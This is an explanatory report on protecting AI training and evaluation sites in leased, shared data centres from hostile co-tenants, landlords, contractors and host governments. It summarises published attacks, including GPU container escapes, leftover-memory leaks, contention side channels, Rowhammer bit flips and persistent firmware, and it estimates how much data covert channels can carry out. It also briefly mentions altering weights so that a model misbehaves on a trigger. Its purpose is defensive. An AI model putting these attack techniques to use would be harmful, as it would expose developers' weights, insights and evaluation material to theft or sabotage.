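# Securing Shared AI Training and Evaluation Sites against Hostile Neighbours

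## Shared AI sites, their neighbours and what is at stake

An AI training site is a data centre, or part of one, where a company makes an AI model by running one calculation on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. An evaluation site is a computing environment where somebody tests a model, for instance to see whether it could help a criminal break into computer networks. Developers often do not own everything this work requires. They lease halls from landlords, share power and cooling with other tenants, let contractors in to replace broken parts, and put machines in countries whose governments have their own interests. Securing a shared site means protecting the model, and the work on it, from parties who have a right to be nearby but may be hostile.

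### What a training cluster consists of

The chips that do the arithmetic are called accelerators, and most are GPUs (graphics processors, originally designed for drawing images). A training cluster is many accelerators wired together to work on a single model. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides such a cluster into four zones. The paper is a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for public comment in July 2026, and it adapts an earlier NIST scheme for scientific supercomputers.

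The computing zone holds racks of servers, which contain the accelerators. A large cluster has tens of thousands of them. Very fast links join the accelerators within a rack, and another fast network joins the racks. Together these links form the cluster's fabric, which matters about as much as the chips. In a common arrangement, each accelerator computes small corrections to the model's parameters from its own share of the training data. All the accelerators then pool their corrections before any of them starts the next step, and they repeat this throughout the run. Traffic therefore comes in bursts, and one slow or broken part can hold up the rest.

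The data storage zone holds the model and its training data, mostly raw text, images, video and documents. It also receives checkpoints, which are copies of the model and its training state that the cluster writes out at intervals. Guo and Tomlinson explain that checkpoints are essential because hardware at this density fails daily, sometimes hourly, and a single server failure can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks. With a recent checkpoint, the operators lose some hours of work instead of all of it.

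Users, administrators and outside data enter through the access zone, which checks people's identities and contains the machines that move large datasets in and out. If the site also serves customers, their requests arrive here too, at a gateway that passes them to the model and can log both requests and responses.

Finally, operators use the management zone to schedule jobs, configure machines and watch for trouble. They reach each server over a management network, separate from the fabric, that connects to the baseboard management controller, a small extra processor on the server's main board. An operator can use this controller to restart the server, change how it starts up and install new firmware (the low-level software inside the hardware) without the operating system's help. Although the management network carries no training data, whoever controls it has a great deal of power over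 the cluster.

All four zones consist of computers and cables. Guo and Tomlinson explicitly exclude the site perimeter, the building, the systems that run power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff. A parallel effort is to cover these. In a leased hall, the exclusions include nearly everything the landlord controls.

An evaluation site has much the same parts as a training site but is smaller, because running a finished model takes far fewer accelerators than training one. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while testers give it questions and tasks. If the tests let the model write and run programs, the testers need sandboxes, isolated workspaces from which the programs cannot reach anything else. The bigger difference is that an outside evaluator and the developer have to keep secrets from each other inside one environment. The evaluator brings test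 material that the developer should not see, and the developer brings a model that the evaluator should be able to use but not copy. The planning literature has been slow to provide for this. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American research organisation RAND (2024), supplied much of the field's vocabulary and considered five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at another organisation that runs the model independently. None of these fits well when an outside evaluator works inside the developer's own hall.

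### Who counts as an adversarial neighbour

An adversarial neighbour is a party with hostile aims that is lawfully close to a site, either physically or on the network. Renting space is the simplest way to get this close. A remote hacker may have the same aims but must work from a distance, through whatever the site exposes to the outside. A trespasser is on the site unlawfully, so a guard who finds him can remove him, but the guard cannot do the same to a neighbour. Keycards, cameras and visitor logs are used to separate people with permission from those without it, and a neighbour has permission, as well as a power supply and a lease of several years.

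One party can move between these positions. A hacker can become a neighbour remotely by renting a virtual machine on the server that also runs his target's job.

Nearness comes in degrees. The table runs from the closest to the most distant.

| Degree | What the two parties share | A lawful way to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Same chip | One accelerator's circuits and memory, at once or in turn | Renting a fraction of a GPU |
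| Same server | Main processor, main memory, power supply | Renting a virtual machine, or one GPU out of several |
| Same fabric | The fast internal network and its switches, often the storage | Renting a block of servers in a larger cluster |
| Same hall | Air, floor, cable trays and the door | Leasing racks, or servicing them |
| Same campus | Walls and ceilings, power feed, cooling plant, site staff | Leasing another floor or another building |
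| Adjoining land | A boundary, a line of sight, buried cables | Buying or renting the plot |
| Same host country | Law, police, telephone carriers, electricity grid | Being the government, or operating under it |

The table lists neighbours by distance, not by danger. A customer on the same chip may never come within a thousand miles of the building and can act only through software. A host government is last in the table, but it can enter the building with a warrant.

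The definition is easy to apply to a rival who rents the next cage, but harder to apply to parties who have some business at the site.

The landlord is on the site before the tenant arrives, holds the keys, and runs the power and cooling. It is lawfully close to its tenants because it owns the site, so whether it is a hostile neighbour depends only on its aims. Landlords ordinarily have an interest in being trustworthy, because tenants pay them for it. But somebody may buy the company, or a larger tenant or a government may pressure it, and the tenants may learn of this late or never. A landlord can therefore become hostile in the middle of a lease without any change to the site's layout.

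A maintenance contractor can be both a neighbour and an insider, sometimes on the same day. While he repairs a pump that cools two tenants' floors, he is a neighbour to both. When one of them lets him into its hall to replace a server, he has authorised access to that tenant's hardware, and if he abuses it he is an insider. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, an article for the national-security site Lawfare, describe servers that change constantly, often because short-term local contractors are doing routine maintenance. They worry that a technician or tenant with regular access could plant a listening device nearby or swap an ordinary component for a doctored one.

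The host government is the hardest neighbour to fit within the definition, because it writes the law, so the word "lawfully" rules out very little that it might do on its own soil. It can also order a landlord to open a door or a tenant to report what it sees. Such a tenant need not have hostile aims of its own, a point Shah and Feldman raise when they write about Chinese companies bound by Beijing's intelligence laws. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state that has to work in secret, but warns that organisations will find security significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have used state power against targets at home. It is still reasonable to call a hostile host government an adversarial neighbour, but the remedy is different. A tenant can negotiate with a landlord about locks, but it can do little about a hostile government except decide what to bring into the country.

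In all of these cases, the defender can establish where a party is and what it could reach from there, but can only guess at its aims. It is therefore safer to plan around what each party could do from its position if it turned hostile or was coerced.

### How much sharing there is

Some of the sharing happens inside the machines. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centres train and run models for several tenants, and that operators may allocate fractions of an accelerator to keep it busy. They describe a three-way "trust dilemma": users want their data kept private, model owners want their models safe from theft and sabotage, and the operator has to protect the facility from code that users or model owners might bring in. A developer is unlikely to rent fractions of a chip to train its largest model, but might do so for smaller jobs and tests.

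The rest of the sharing happens in buildings through colocation, in which several companies lease racks or halls and use the same power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman say colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centres worldwide and roughly a fifth of global computing capacity. They name no source for either figure in the text, but closely matching figures for both appear elsewhere.

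The 90 percent figure very probably comes from ABI Research's *How Many Data Centers Are There and Where Are They Being Built?* (2024). ABI, a market research firm, forecast 6,111 public data centres for the end of 2025, of which 5,544, or 91 percent, would be colocation sites. This is a share of sites, so a small suburban building counts as much as a giant campus. The "public" total includes only colocation sites and those of the hyperscalers, the handful of very large cloud companies, so it leaves out data centres that ordinary firms run for themselves.

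The one-fifth figure appears to come from Synergy Research Group, another market research firm. *Hyperscalers Make Up Nearly Half of Global Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports Synergy's finding that hyperscalers account for 48 percent of world capacity, data centers on the premises of the companies that use them for 32 percent, and colocation outside the hyperscalers for 20 percent. A year earlier, the colocation share was 22 percent, according to Synergy's *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators* (2025). Colocation's share is falling, but its capacity still grows by nearly a tenth each year, according to Synergy's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*.

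Both of Shah and Feldman's figures are probably traceable. They differ mostly because there are many colocation buildings, but most are small compared with a hyperscaler's.

Nearly two fifths of the world's capacity is in rented buildings if the hyperscalers' leased sites are included. According to the same split, hyperscalers hold 48 percent of capacity and lease 40 percent of that, which is about 19 percent of the world total. The other 20 percent brings the rented share to about 39 percent. A hyperscaler that leases an entire building doesn't share it with a rival, but it still has a landlord who uses contractors.

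None of these numbers is specific to AI, and none measures how often rivals end up side by side. Shah and Feldman rely on circumstantial evidence for that. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions on facilities in Southeast Asia, and American firms are looking for space in the same markets. Vacancy has been close to zero for three years, so tenants have little choice, and landlords rarely advertise who else is on the floor. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich predict in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that the need for energy and permits will push many more AI data centres outside the West.

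That makes it likely that American and Chinese AI companies share buildings somewhere. But Shah and Feldman name no building where this happens and no theft that began that way. Their one concrete case is a Chinese-owned facility in Wyoming that US officials shut down in 2024 over concerns about a nearby missile base. There is good evidence that computing is commonly done in rented space, but the case that rivals share buildings where frontier models are trained rests so far on a fairly convincing argument from market conditions.

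### What a neighbour might take or break

The obvious target for theft is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. RAND focused on them because they are the product of all the spending on data, computing and research that went into training. It cited 2024 estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to run a model on a thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief avoids the training costs and has to pay only to run the model, and the developer can't monitor or restrict how the stolen copy is used. The size of the weights helps the defender, since, as IAPS points out, nobody can memorise terabytes of data or read them out over the telephone.

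Checkpoints also contain the weights, at an earlier stage, plus whatever else the cluster needs to resume training. They are listed separately because there are so many of them and the cluster saves them automatically, on a schedule, to storage that may be guarded less closely than the final model. RAND lists spare, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways around an otherwise sound security system. A late checkpoint is nearly as valuable as the finished weights, and a thief with enough accelerators can continue training from it.

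*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a sequel to RAND's study of model weights, defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They matter because they let developers get better performance from the same amount of computation. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year.

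Insights range from a sentence or two to training pipelines of tens of thousands of lines of code. How well a company can keep one secret depends on the insight's size and complexity, how many people need it for their work, where it is written down (if anywhere), and whether outsiders can infer it from the model's behaviour. Being valuable doesn't make an insight harder to leak. Participants in the RAND workshop behind the study thought that something as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

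A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but gets only one model. A stolen insight improves every model the thief trains from then on, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A criminal gang usually lacks these and would have to sell the idea. A rival developer already has them, so it is the neighbour that gains most from an overheard conversation.

An evaluation site also holds the test material, meaning the questions, the tasks and the rules for scoring them. This material is valuable because the model has never been exposed to it. If a developer gets hold of the questions and trains on them, even by accident, a good score no longer means much. The evaluator owns the test material and most needs to protect it from the developer hosting the evaluation, which is the potentially adversarial neighbour in this case.

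The last thing at stake is the site's uninterrupted operation. A rival who disrupts the site and sets a competitor back by two months may gain as much as one who steals something.

Security engineers usually sort such losses into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when the wrong person learns something, as when a technician copies the weights. Integrity fails when somebody makes an unauthorised change. An attacker who alters some of a model's stored numbers may make it slightly less capable or, with more difficulty, make it misbehave only in response to some trigger. Such a change can be hard to notice because defective chips also cause unreported arithmetic errors, which Guo and Tomlinson list under silent data corruption. Availability fails when owners can't use a system when they need it, as when a cooling failure shuts down the accelerators and stops the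 training run.

The three are not equally difficult for a neighbour. A thief has to get something out of the building, but a saboteur who only wants delay may need no more than access to a valve in the landlord's plant room. Both RAND studies deal almost entirely with theft, which matters when using the scale they share.

### Attackers and security levels

Calling a site secure means little without specifying the attacker. RAND therefore defined five operational capacities, which describe an attacking operation by its people, time and money. It matched each with the Security Level (SL) a site would need to withstand it.

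| Capacity | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical actors | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders | SL3 |
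| OC4 | A hundred people of varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | A thousand people, years ahead of public knowledge, over several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The budgets exclude what an attacker already has, which for OC4 and OC5 includes a state's infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

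For each level, RAND listed the minimum security measures that experts would expect to find. Each list includes the measures from the levels below. The SL2 list includes visitor logs, and SL3 adds sweeps of the premises for unauthorised devices. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored, and SL5 adds supervision of anyone who approaches the weights. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND words its claims more cautiously at the top level than at the bottom: an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the strongest operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for anyone.

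The scale is fairly reliable at the bottom, since the specialists RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed deeply about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are informed judgment, and no one has tested them directly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a parallel set of levels for insights with the help of twenty experts. A company can reasonably choose different levels for its weights and its insights, so a single "SL4" label doesn't make clear which of them it covers.

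Neighbours don't fit neatly into RAND's scale of attackers. By definition, outside attackers in the three weaker classes start with no access to the organisation, but a lease is a large step towards access and costs only the rent. RAND's experts rated eight of their 38 types of attack as probably infeasible for the three weaker classes and feasible for the stronger ones. Where distance stopped the weaker attackers, a lease removes that obstacle. Renting a rack in the same hall doesn't make an OC3 group better at writing malicious software, but the defender would do well to rank the group higher for planting a device or listening through a partition. RAND tells readers to adapt when an attacker's abilities differ from its category, and tenancy is a clear case for doing so.

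*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since described the top level in more detail. It is a draft, at version 0.1, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and colocation providers. The task force wants AI developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft contains 43 controls in ten families. A control is a specific requirement, such as two people having to approve a critical operation. The draft is an overlay on NIST's general catalogue of security controls, so it lists what SL5 adds or changes without restating the ordinary requirements, which it assumes.

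The attacker in the draft is RAND's OC5, with a thousand people and up to $1 billion. The typical defender is a company close to fully automating AI research, whose models' value comes increasingly from research inside the company and less from serving customers. According to the draft, rival states would have strong reasons to acquire such models or to keep others from having them. Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect a wider set of assets than RAND's weights study did. They include research software, the data that goes into a model and its outputs, and they want confidentiality, integrity and availability for all of it.

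This first version concentrates on what takes years to arrange: buildings, hardware and vetted staff. The draft calls for facilities built to the rules that US intelligence agencies use for their secure rooms, and stresses that nobody can retrofit a building to that standard at short notice. This is awkward for a developer that rents its hall, because it needs the landlord's consent to alter the building. The draft also acknowledges unsettled questions, including whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without a government's help.

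### The leased halls, an invented example

It helps to have one building in mind. The following case is invented, and no real company or site stands behind it.

A developer leases two halls of a colocation building in a foreign country and installs a training cluster there. An affiliate of a rival developer rents the floor above under an equally valid lease. The landlord runs the power and cooling and controls door access, and its contractors serve both tenants. An outside evaluator that tests the developer's models keeps its test material in a rack of its own equipment in one of the developer's halls.

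The model in question has one trillion parameters (another word for the weights), and the developer stores each of them in 8 bits, a compact format of the kind that AI data centres increasingly use. Eight bits are one byte, so the weights come to

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte,

which fits on a single portable drive. At 16 bits each they would take up two terabytes. A checkpoint is larger than the bare weights, because it also records the state of the training.

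On the scale of nearness, the affiliate is on the same campus, separated from the accelerators by a floor slab. The developer believes the affiliate is not on its fabric, but only the landlord knows where all the cables in the building run. The contractors are neighbours while they work in the plant room and become potential insiders as soon as someone lets them into a hall. The evaluator is in the same hall and also needs some connection to the model in order to test it. The host government is the furthest away, but it can give orders to the landlord and to everyone who works there.

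The affiliate has the most to gain. It could use the weights immediately and the insights for years, and a month's outage downstairs would benefit its parent company. But it may have taken the floor simply because no other was free.

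## Isolation between tenants on the same machine

The closest neighbours rent computing time on a server that also runs the developer's job, and isolation is meant to keep the two apart.

Isolation is a claim about what one tenant's actions can reveal to another tenant or change for it. The strictest version is called noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. Suppose tenant A runs job *a* and tenant B runs job *b*. A learns nothing about B if

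view_A(a, b) = view_A(a, b′) for every a, b and b′,

that is, if everything A can observe, including how long its own work takes, stays the same whatever B runs. B's job is safe from tampering if the same holds for B's results whatever A runs. No shared server meets this standard, because a busy neighbour always slows the others down a little. A useful claim of isolation therefore has to specify which parts of the machine it covers and how much leakage it allows.

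A neighbour can learn another tenant's secrets in three ways. It can break out of its own environment and reach the other tenant's files or memory (escape). It can read data that a previous job left behind on shared hardware (residue). It can also stay within its own environment and work out what the other tenant is doing from competition for shared parts, usually by noticing that its own work slows down (inference). Each of these calls for a different remedy.

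### Ways of sharing a server

Containers are the lightest way to divide a server. Each is a packaged program with its own view of files and processes, but all share one kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor gives it a share of the real hardware.

Operators also have to divide the GPUs. With time-slicing, jobs take turns on the whole chip, usually for a few milliseconds each. Hardware partitioning splits the chip into fixed parts, each with its own computing units and memory. NVIDIA calls its version Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG. The simplest arrangement, often called "bare metal" rental, is to give one customer the whole server.

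| Arrangement | What separates the tenants | What a tenant has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Containers | Rules that the kernel enforces | The kernel, the GPU driver and the software that starts containers |
| Virtual machines | The hypervisor, and hardware limits on which memory each device can reach | The hypervisor, the firmware and the server's memory hardware |
| Time-slicing | Turns on the chip and separate memory addresses | The GPU's scheduler, its driver and the clearing of memory between turns |
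| Hardware partitioning | Separate computing units and memory | The chip's design, the driver, and whatever the partitions still have in common |
| Whole server | The absence of other customers | The firmware, the cleaning after the last customer, the operator and the networks outside |

Operators often combine these methods, and a tenant's isolation depends more on the combination than on what it is called. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, a module that joins an Arm processor to a data-centre GPU. Tenants on a GH200 can have separate MIG partitions, but they use them from containers that share a GPU driver. NVIDIA sells software that gives each tenant its own driver, but not for Arm machines. A customer who buys a MIG partition on a GH200 is therefore separated from other tenants in the chip, but much less so in the software around it.

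### Escape

The best-known recent escapes involved the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. In September 2024, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw that let an attacker with a malicious container reach the host's file system and from there take over the server. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and the company issued another in February 2025. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed another flaw with much the same result, in which a helper program with high privileges accepted settings from the container it was preparing.

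To exploit either flaw, an attacker only had to run his own container on a server with a vulnerable version of the toolkit, and many GPU clouds sell this kind of container access. Neither flaw depended on the size of the victim's model or on a particular GPU. An attacker who escaped the container could read a neighbour's weights as files, at full disk speed.

The immediate fix was to update the toolkit. Wiz also advised operators not to rely on containers as the only barrier between customers. If each customer's containers run inside a separate virtual machine, an attacker who breaks out of a container finds only his own jobs, and needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach other customers' jobs. Guo and Tomlinson warn that breakouts from virtual machines happen too, so this makes an escape harder but not impossible.

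### Residue

When a job ends, its data stays in memory until something overwrites it. Guo and Tomlinson list poorly cleared GPU memory among the ways a later tenant could read an earlier one's data.

In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf showed that some GPUs did not clear their small, fast on-chip memory between programs, so one user's program could read data left by another's. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a gaming card, a program could collect about 181 megabytes of this data for each query another user sent to a 7-billion-parameter language model, which was enough to reconstruct the model's answers.

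The flaw affected certain GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. NVIDIA said its products were not affected. Apple fixed the flaw in its newest chips at the time, Qualcomm and Imagination released patches, and AMD announced an optional mode that clears the memory and stops different users' programs from running side by side. Patched machines are now mostly protected from the attack.

Residue is the easiest of these failures to fix, since the operator only has to overwrite the memory. But a tenant usually can't check whether the operator has done so. A careful developer can have its programs clear their memory before exiting, though this doesn't help if a program crashes first.

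### Inference from contention

A side channel is an unintended leak of information through something like timing, power use or heat. On a shared server, the usual source is contention, which occurs when two jobs need the same part of the machine at the same moment and one has to wait.

*Leaky DNN* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was an early demonstration of an attack on a time-sliced GPU. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) report in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that the attackers used delays as the chip switched between jobs to work out the structure of a neighbour's neural network, including the dimensions of its layers. If the design is new, a thief may gain an algorithmic insight this way, though not the weights.

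Time-slicing a GPU still leaks information between tenants. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that a neighbour on a time-sliced A100, a data-centre GPU, could tell which of two known configurations a model was running. But the spying slowed the model roughly three- to fivefold, and a process in a separate MIG partition detected nothing.

That result favours hardware partitioning, but MIG has its own leaks. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each region of the main processor's memory, and moves busy regions into the GPU's faster memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that all the MIG partitions share one pool of counters. One tenant's activity can push another tenant's counters out of the pool, which changes when the other tenant's data moves. The shared driver also takes longer to move data when a neighbour keeps it busy.

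The attackers used these delays to identify which of several programs or language models a neighbour was running, with around 90 percent accuracy or more. Accuracy across 20 models fell to 72 percent when they trained their classifier on a machine at one provider and tested it at another. They also estimated how much text a 1-billion-parameter model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, provided the model handled one request at a time.

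NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but didn't consider them a security issue. It said that the leakage was coarse and that customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. That seems right, though NVIDIA is also right that the leak is coarse. The researchers propose giving each partition its own counters and isolating its use of the driver, which means changing both hardware and software.

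Giving each tenant a separate GPU removes contention inside the chip, but the GPUs still share the server's main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a language model on one GPU and a spying program on another. The spying program timed reads of its own data in main memory. These reads slowed whenever the model wrote to main memory, because both went through the same memory controller. The delay depended mainly on how many separate pages of memory the model accessed, and much less on how much data it moved.

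The spy could estimate the length of the model's answer from how long the slowdown lasted. When answer lengths were controlled, the spy's estimates matched the true order almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99). The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model could stop at any point up to a limit. The spy could sometimes detect refusals from models that refuse forbidden requests briefly, but not from Mistral-7B, which answered such requests at full length.

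These results are for models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters that kept part of their data in main memory and wrote to it steadily. Requests had to arrive one at a time, with pauses between them. Even then, the attack worked on only six of nine fresh runs of the larger models. Song and colleagues could measure no leakage from a common production set-up for serving models, which writes to main memory in short bursts.

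They also found a simple remedy, which is to put the tenants on different memory controllers. In a separate test of placement, activity on the other GPU delayed the spy's reads by 336 billionths of a second when the tenants shared a controller and by 0.3 billionths when they did not. An operator with a two-processor server can often arrange this by assigning one tenant to each processor. A real language model, measured on another machine, had a much weaker effect even without this separation, about 6 billionths. Switching off the hardware that translates memory addresses for the GPUs also removed the signal, but it would be a poor trade because that hardware restricts which memory a GPU can reach.

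The links between GPUs can leak information as well. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2025) told apart 18 scientific and machine-learning programs, with a score of about 98 percent, using contention on NVLink and traffic counters that ordinary users could read. Some of the leakage crossed between virtual machines on Google's cloud. Restricting access to the counters removes part of the problem, and not assigning linked GPUs to different tenants removes the rest. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that attacks based on contention between GPUs need to saturate the link, which gets harder as links become faster.

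### How much can leak this way

A covert channel is a hidden path that somebody inside uses to leak data deliberately, unlike the attacks above, where the victim leaks it by accident. For example, a malicious program in the developer's job can signal to a neighbour by creating contention. Researchers measure covert channels in bits per second, which can be used to estimate how much data a thief could extract.

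The one-terabyte model in the leased halls comes to 8 trillion bits. A page of notes with 3,000 characters is about 24,000 bits.

| Channel | Speed | Time for a page of notes | Time for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory, separate GPUs (Song and colleagues) | 20 bits per second | 20 minutes | About 12,700 years |
| Counters, separate MIG partitions (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | 8,500 bits per second | 3 seconds | About 30 years |
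| NVLink (*NVBleed*) | 70,000 bits per second | A third of a second | About 3.6 years |

These times don't account for errors, which would lengthen them. Contention is therefore a poor way to steal a frontier model, but it works well for stealing an algorithmic insight or the encryption key that protects the weights. A covert channel also requires an accomplice's program in the victim's environment, so a developer that controls what runs in its jobs has already done much to prevent one.

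### Memory disturbance

A neighbour can also change data that it can't read. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. In an attack known as Rowhammer, rapid, repeated use of one row of cells drains charge from the rows beside it, which can change a stored 1 to a 0 or the reverse. Software permissions don't prevent this because they don't control what happens between adjacent cells.

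*GPUHammer* (2025) extended the technique to NVIDIA GPUs. The researchers made a model much less accurate by altering a few of its stored numbers on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some clouds also rent out. They found only about 16 flipped bits per gigabyte. NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the card can repair any single flipped bit in a small block and detect two.

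Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *GPUThor* that this is not enough. With ECC off, they produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000 and 378,000 on the smaller A5000. At those rates, two or three flips sometimes fall in the same block. With ECC on, the A6000 had roughly one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error put the card out of use until somebody reset it. Three flips in one block can corrupt data without ECC detecting them.

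Lin and colleagues also used the errors to gain administrator rights on the A6000 with ECC on. In that case, an integrity failure leads to an escape, and the attacker can read anything on the machine. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and the large cloud companies in April 2026.

ECC is still worth having, because it stops the weaker attacks and makes many of the stronger ones show up as crashes. A developer can also periodically check the weights in memory against a known checksum. But where the stakes are high, the reliable remedy is to keep untrusted users from running programs on these cards.

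### From test machines to frontier clusters

Nobody has published any of these attacks against a training run of frontier size. Fu and colleagues spied on a model with 30 billion parameters, and the largest model Song and colleagues tested had 14 billion. The model in the leased halls has a trillion. Most of the experiments used a single server, and the memory-disturbance results come from workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. Large training clusters mostly use high-bandwidth memory instead. *GPUThor* didn't test cards with this memory, so it doesn't establish whether they are safe.

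A large training run is likely to leak less because it fills whole servers, so there is usually no other tenant on the machine to eavesdrop. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, add that developers train on tightly managed clusters and that the weights keep changing during training. A finished model is more exposed because its weights sit unchanged for long periods on rented machines in many places.

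But researchers rarely get to attack a frontier cluster, so the lack of published attacks is weak evidence. Frontier developers also run many small jobs to try out new methods and test early models. These jobs resemble the ones in the experiments and may contain the insights a rival wants most. The container escapes, by contrast, would work just as well against a large model as a small one.

### Does renting whole servers solve the problem?

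Renting whole servers is the best single measure in this section, because it largely ensures that no stranger is on the machine to escape from a container or measure contention. But it depends on several assumptions, some of which are weaker than they look.

A dangerous neighbour may be on a different server. NVLink can now join all the accelerators in a rack, so two customers with separate servers may still share one very fast link. Jain and colleagues list another tenant's GPU on the same link as one position from which an attacker could potentially reach the weights. A developer should therefore rent everything that the link connects, which can mean a full rack. Exclusive use of a server also does not isolate the storage and management network it connects to.

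The argument also depends on nobody else controlling the server during the lease. Renting the whole server removes the other customers, but the operator still owns the hardware. The customer controls the operating system, and the operator can usually access the server below that level through the management controller.

The weakest assumption is that the server arrives clean. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive a reinstalled operating system and even a new disk. They list bare-metal rental as one way an attacker can get the access needed to plant it. Renting a whole server can therefore be worse in this respect than renting a virtual machine, because the previous customer had more control over the hardware.

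In 2019 the security company Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server from IBM's cloud and made a harmless change to the management controller's firmware. It then returned the server and rented the same one again. IBM's cleaning had removed a user account the researchers had added, but the altered firmware was still there. IBM responded by overwriting that firmware between customers.

Proper cleaning covers every component that stores firmware, including the network cards, GPUs and storage controllers. The operator should overwrite the firmware on each with a known good version, and a protected chip should check the firmware's signature before the server starts. The operator also has to erase the disks and memory. Since customers can rarely inspect this work, keeping the same servers for a long time is safer than renting different ones every week. A customer can also protect the data left on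 its disks by encrypting them from the start and destroying the keys when it leaves.

Finally, somebody has to pay for the unused accelerators. If a job needs *n* accelerators and the operator rents them only in blocks of *g*, the idle share is

1 − n / (g × ⌈n/g⌉),

where ⌈n/g⌉ is the number of blocks, rounded up. Servers often hold 8 accelerators, and some current racks link 72.

| Accelerators needed | Idle share, servers of 8 | Idle share, racks of 72 |
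|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 98.6% |
| 9 | 43.8% | 87.5% |
| 100 | 3.8% | 30.6% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.1% |

Exclusive use therefore wastes almost no capacity for a large training run, but a great deal for a small test. A developer can recover most of that waste by putting several of its own small jobs on one server. Data could still leak between its own teams, but this is usually a much smaller problem than leaks to a rival. Cleaning also adds some idle time, which matters more when customers change often.

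### The leased halls

The developer in the invented example installed its own cluster, so the rival's affiliate upstairs has no account on the machines and can't use any of the attacks in this section. That could change if the developer sold spare capacity between training runs, since the affiliate could rent some through a reseller under another name. The developer should either refuse outside customers or give them separate racks with separate storage.

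The evaluator needs more thought, because it has a legitimate reason to run programs near the model. The developer could give each evaluation a whole server. This model's weights take up a terabyte, so with 192 gigabytes of memory per accelerator they need six of the server's eight accelerators, and the other two provide working space for the model's answers. Letting another job onto that server would save at most a quarter of its capacity, so it would make little sense. The evaluator's test programs can run in virtual machines on another server, so that an escape from one of them doesn't lead straight to the weights.

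In a cluster where parts fail every day, contractors will often bring in replacement servers, some of them refurbished. The developer should treat each one as if a stranger had just used it, and reinstall its firmware before connecting it to the cluster. The developer should also keep or destroy the disks from every server that leaves, since they may hold a recent checkpoint.

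## Signals that leave the equipment: radiation, power, heat and sound

A working computer gives off radio waves, disturbs the voltage on its power cable, warms the air and makes noise. These unintentional signals are called emanations, and they become a security problem when an outsider can use them to work out what the equipment is doing. A neighbour can measure them without an account on the machine, given a good place for an antenna, a microphone or a voltmeter.

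### Why computation leaks

A chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage. Changing a bit moves a small electric charge, so the current a chip draws at any instant depends partly on how many bits are changing, which depends on the data. If a register (a small store inside the processor) goes from 3 to 5, or 0011 to 0101 in binary, two bits change. If it goes from 3 to 12, or 0011 to 1100, all four change, and the chip draws slightly more current.

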